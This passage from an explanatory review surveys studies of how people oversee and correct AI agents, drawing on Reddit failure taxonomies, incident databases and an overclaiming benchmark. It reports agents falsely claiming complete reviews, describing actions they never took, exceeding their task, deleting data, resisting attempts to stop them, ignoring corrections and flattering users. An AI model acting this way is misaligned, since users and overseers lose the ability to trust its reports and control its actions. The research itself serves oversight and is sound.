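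The user has to find a mistake before undoing it. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested VibeTrace, which turns the record of a coding run into a visual overview. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions, such as where an error occurred or what caused it, about ten excerpts from real sessions. They understood the runs better and more quickly with the overview than with an ordinary terminal log. However, participants who were asked about an error already knew there was one, while users reviewing their own agent's work have to suspect it first.

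### Five barriers for new users

Shome and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary people could use agents for the jobs that companies advertise. They reviewed the marketing of 102 products, then gave 31 people who had never used an agent two tasks each. Participants planned a three-day holiday, made slides for a ten-minute talk, or decided how to spend $2,000 on their own development. They used Operator or Manus, another general-purpose agent, and thought aloud while they worked. The researchers identified five barriers:

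- **Wrong expectations.** Participants didn't know what the agent could do or how much detail it needed. Some gave it only the first step, and it treated that step as the whole task. Others felt that their first message had to be perfect.
- **Trust that the agent had not earned.** People hesitated to hand over passwords, and the agents sometimes made personal choices without asking. One participant wanted a say in the number of beds and the view from the hotel room.
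- **One style of collaboration.** Some participants wanted to shape every slide and others wanted only the result, but the agents generally assumed that users wanted little involvement. Several people asked for a way to pause or stop the agent.
- **Too much communication.** The agents buried important milestones in long, uniform logs. Participants also found it tiring to put connected preferences into words, such as the trade-off between a flight's stops, departure time and air miles.
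- **Poor self-assessment.** Agents repeated failing steps or froze without an error message. Fourteen of the 31 participants met at least one operational error, and many of those using Operator did not realise that anything had gone wrong.

Most participants liked the agents anyway and generally completed the tasks, which the researchers had kept simple. Operator has since become part of ChatGPT's agent, so some of the technical failures may be gone. It will be harder to settle how much an agent should show, because some participants wanted regular updates and others wanted none.

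### What complaints and incident reports can show

Experienced users have different complaints. For *Babysitting AI Agents* (October 2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI, most of them written by programmers and other technical users. The researchers developed a list of 23 kinds of failure, first by reading posts and then with help from a language model. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts. Compared with human readers, it was usually right when it reported a failure but missed about a third of them. The researchers sorted the failures into seven groups:

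| Group | Share of failures | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|
| Wasting resources or stopping too early | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%) |
| Not following instructions or plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
| Misreporting | 17.3% | Reporting actions it never took (10.3%) |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | Going beyond the task (7.5%) |
| Poor social behaviour | 6.8% | Overconfidence (3.6%) |
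| Exposing information | 2.5% | |
| Passing a check but missing its purpose | 1.9% | |

In another 11.5% of the failures, the agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved, so watching an agent is still useful after agreeing on a plan. In 4.2%, the agent took consequential steps without asking, and in only 1.2% did it ask for permission needlessly.

Agents may ask unnecessary questions more often than the Reddit posts suggest, because people choose what to post and few would write about one unnecessary question. Mittal and colleagues checked whether the posts reflect how common each kind of failure is by asking 73 experienced users to read short scenarios and say whether they had experienced the same kind. A failure's rank on Reddit had practically no correlation with how many people had experienced it. Excessive flattery or apology, for example, made up 1.3%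 of the Reddit failures, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it. None of the participants mentioned it when they had to describe a failure from memory.

Complaints are therefore good evidence that a kind of failure exists and what it looks like to a user, but not how common it is. They also leave out failures that nobody noticed. Participants expected the most serious kinds of failure to be the hardest to notice, which suggests that some of the worst are missing from the posts.

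In a November 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues studied incidents that had become public. They searched two databases of AI incidents, with 3,754 records in total, for the names of agent products, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" or "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates and checking the original reports, they kept 695 incidents in which an interaction between a person and an agent had gone wrong and caused harm. They also checked 280 records that the search had not returned and found 23 more that belonged in the collection.

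The researchers defined 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could involve several. In 60 of the 695 incidents (8.6%), someone could see the problem but had no real chance to stop the action before it took effect. Fifty-four of these involved agents that worked largely on their own, such as the one that deleted Jer Crane's database in nine seconds. In 42 incidents, including Summer Yue's, somebody tried and failed to stop the agent or hand the problem to a person. A separate category, also with 42 incidents, covers harm that those affected could not undo or repair. In 152 incidents, an error went unnoticed until it had affected later actions or other people.

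These counts can't measure how often users intervene in time, because the researchers excluded cases without an actual failure or harm. A user who stopped an agent just before a deletion would not appear. In addition, about two thirds of the incidents involved systems with little autonomy, including chatbots that posed as therapists. The collection is more useful as a source of questions for designers. Someone building the hotel agent could ask whether the user can stop a payment after the agent has clicked "Book", and whether the stop button works from a phone.

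### Do corrections take hold?

Even a correction that arrives in time may not work. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) found that chat models' performance fell by 39% on average across six kinds of task when a simulated user gave the details over several messages instead of all at once. The models tended to guess too early and then rely on their first attempt. Those models are well out of date, and receiving a new detail is different from being told to stop doing something.

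Tang and colleagues studied more recent sessions, up to April 2026. Only 1,504 of their 16,118 episodes had a visible resolution. In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. In 5.5%, the developer took over, and in 3.0%, the agent corrected itself.

The study can't show how often corrections work, because the other 14,614 episodes have no known outcome. People seldom write to confirm that a problem is solved, and they may fix it themselves without saying so. The study also can't show how often agents succeed in correcting themselves, because it counted a problem only if a developer had objected to it. That leaves out mistakes that agents noticed and repaired before anyone complained.

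It does show that some agents kept asking for confirmation, ignored an existing to-do list, or marked tasks as done without approval, even after users repeatedly objected. The researchers attributed 36.5% of all episodes to agents not following an instruction they had clearly received, and only 4.3% to lost context. If these labels are roughly right, repeating the instruction often won't be enough. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem with stored corrections, which agents could violate even with the corrections in their context.

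Most corrections also come late. Tang and colleagues cite figures from an early version of SWE-chat, in which users interrupted a working agent in 5% of interactions but objected to its output in 41% of turns. By the time users object, the agent may have done a lot more work based on its mistake. Several participants in a study by Shome and colleagues thought it would be faster to start again than to have the agent revise its work. That is reasonable for a slide deck, but someone whose agent has booked the wrong hotel has to cancel the booking before starting again.

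Agents can sometimes be corrected without waiting for the user. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that reads a coding agent's record during the run, looks for known kinds of misbehaviour, and gives the agent guidance on how to correct them. This could help with repeated failing steps, which look much the same whoever the user is. It is less suited to personal preferences, since booking the best-reviewed hotel doesn't look like misbehaviour, even if the user would have preferred another.

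### Can users trust the agent's own report?

Someone who didn't watch the run will probably start with the agent's closing report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (September 2026), by Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, tested whether such reports are accurate. Twelve models reviewed collections of files in five scenarios, such as a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. Each scenario's files all fitted into every model's context, and the instructions asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

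A program then checked the record of each run, counting a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else in the collection. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. A language model compared the reports from these incomplete runs with the record. It found that the agent falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the reports and didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, so 80.4% were misleading. In the other 19.6%, the agent admitted that the review was incomplete.

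Models differed in how they misled the user. This table shows the results of 100 runs each for six of them:

| Model | Covered every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
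| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |

The false claims hid defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

In a further experiment with six models, requiring the agent to share the work among subagents (helpers it starts itself) increased coverage. But when a review remained incomplete, the report was still misleading in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model.

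These rates don't apply to every job. The researchers built demanding scenarios with many connected files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage. The study measured claims about reading, while a user may care more about what the agent changed.

Agents also misreport in ordinary work. In the real sessions Tang and colleagues studied, 22.6% of the episodes involved an inaccurate report, typically a claim that something worked when the developer could see that it didn't. That share grew over time, but the total number of problems per message fell, so agents were not necessarily misreporting more often. One of Mittal and colleagues' participants now always checks the list of changed lines instead of relying on the agent's summary, which is sensible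 for anyone who can read such a list.

### Reports that list constraints and assumptions

Other users need a report that is easier to check. Mittal and colleagues propose that interfaces organise the record around what the user delegated, and that the system provide its own evidence, such as screenshots. A report for the hotel booking could put each requirement next to the result and show where the requirement came from:

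| Requirement | Source | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €150 a night | User's request | €138 | Confirmation page |
| Two adults | User's request | Two adults | Confirmation page |
| Free cancellation | User's edit to the plan | Until 10 March | Booking terms |
| One double bed | Agent's assumption | One double bed | Confirmation page |
| Reviews matter more than location | Agent's assumption | 25 minutes from the station | Map |
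| Compare all suitable hotels | Agent's plan | Opened 12 of 47 | Browser log |

If the two adults are colleagues, the user will see the problem in the fourth row and can still cancel.

The harness should fill in the evidence wherever it can, because it records what the agent opened and did. Smyth and colleagues' program shows that this is feasible for tracking which files an agent read. A product could use the same method to add a line such as "Read something from 31 of 47 files" to every review, regardless of what the agent claims.

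The rows for assumptions are harder to produce. Sidecar's list of open decisions comes close, and one of Pu, Cai and colleagues' participants said it revealed "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about". But a designer in the same study wanted to know where the agent had got the spacing and the font, and instead got a list of choices about algorithms, which she was happy to leave to the agent. An agent makes far more choices than anyone wants to read about, so a report should probably begin with those that will soon be impossible to undo. The report can also include only the assumptions that the model recognises it is making. If the agent never considered the distance from the station, the fifth row may be missing.
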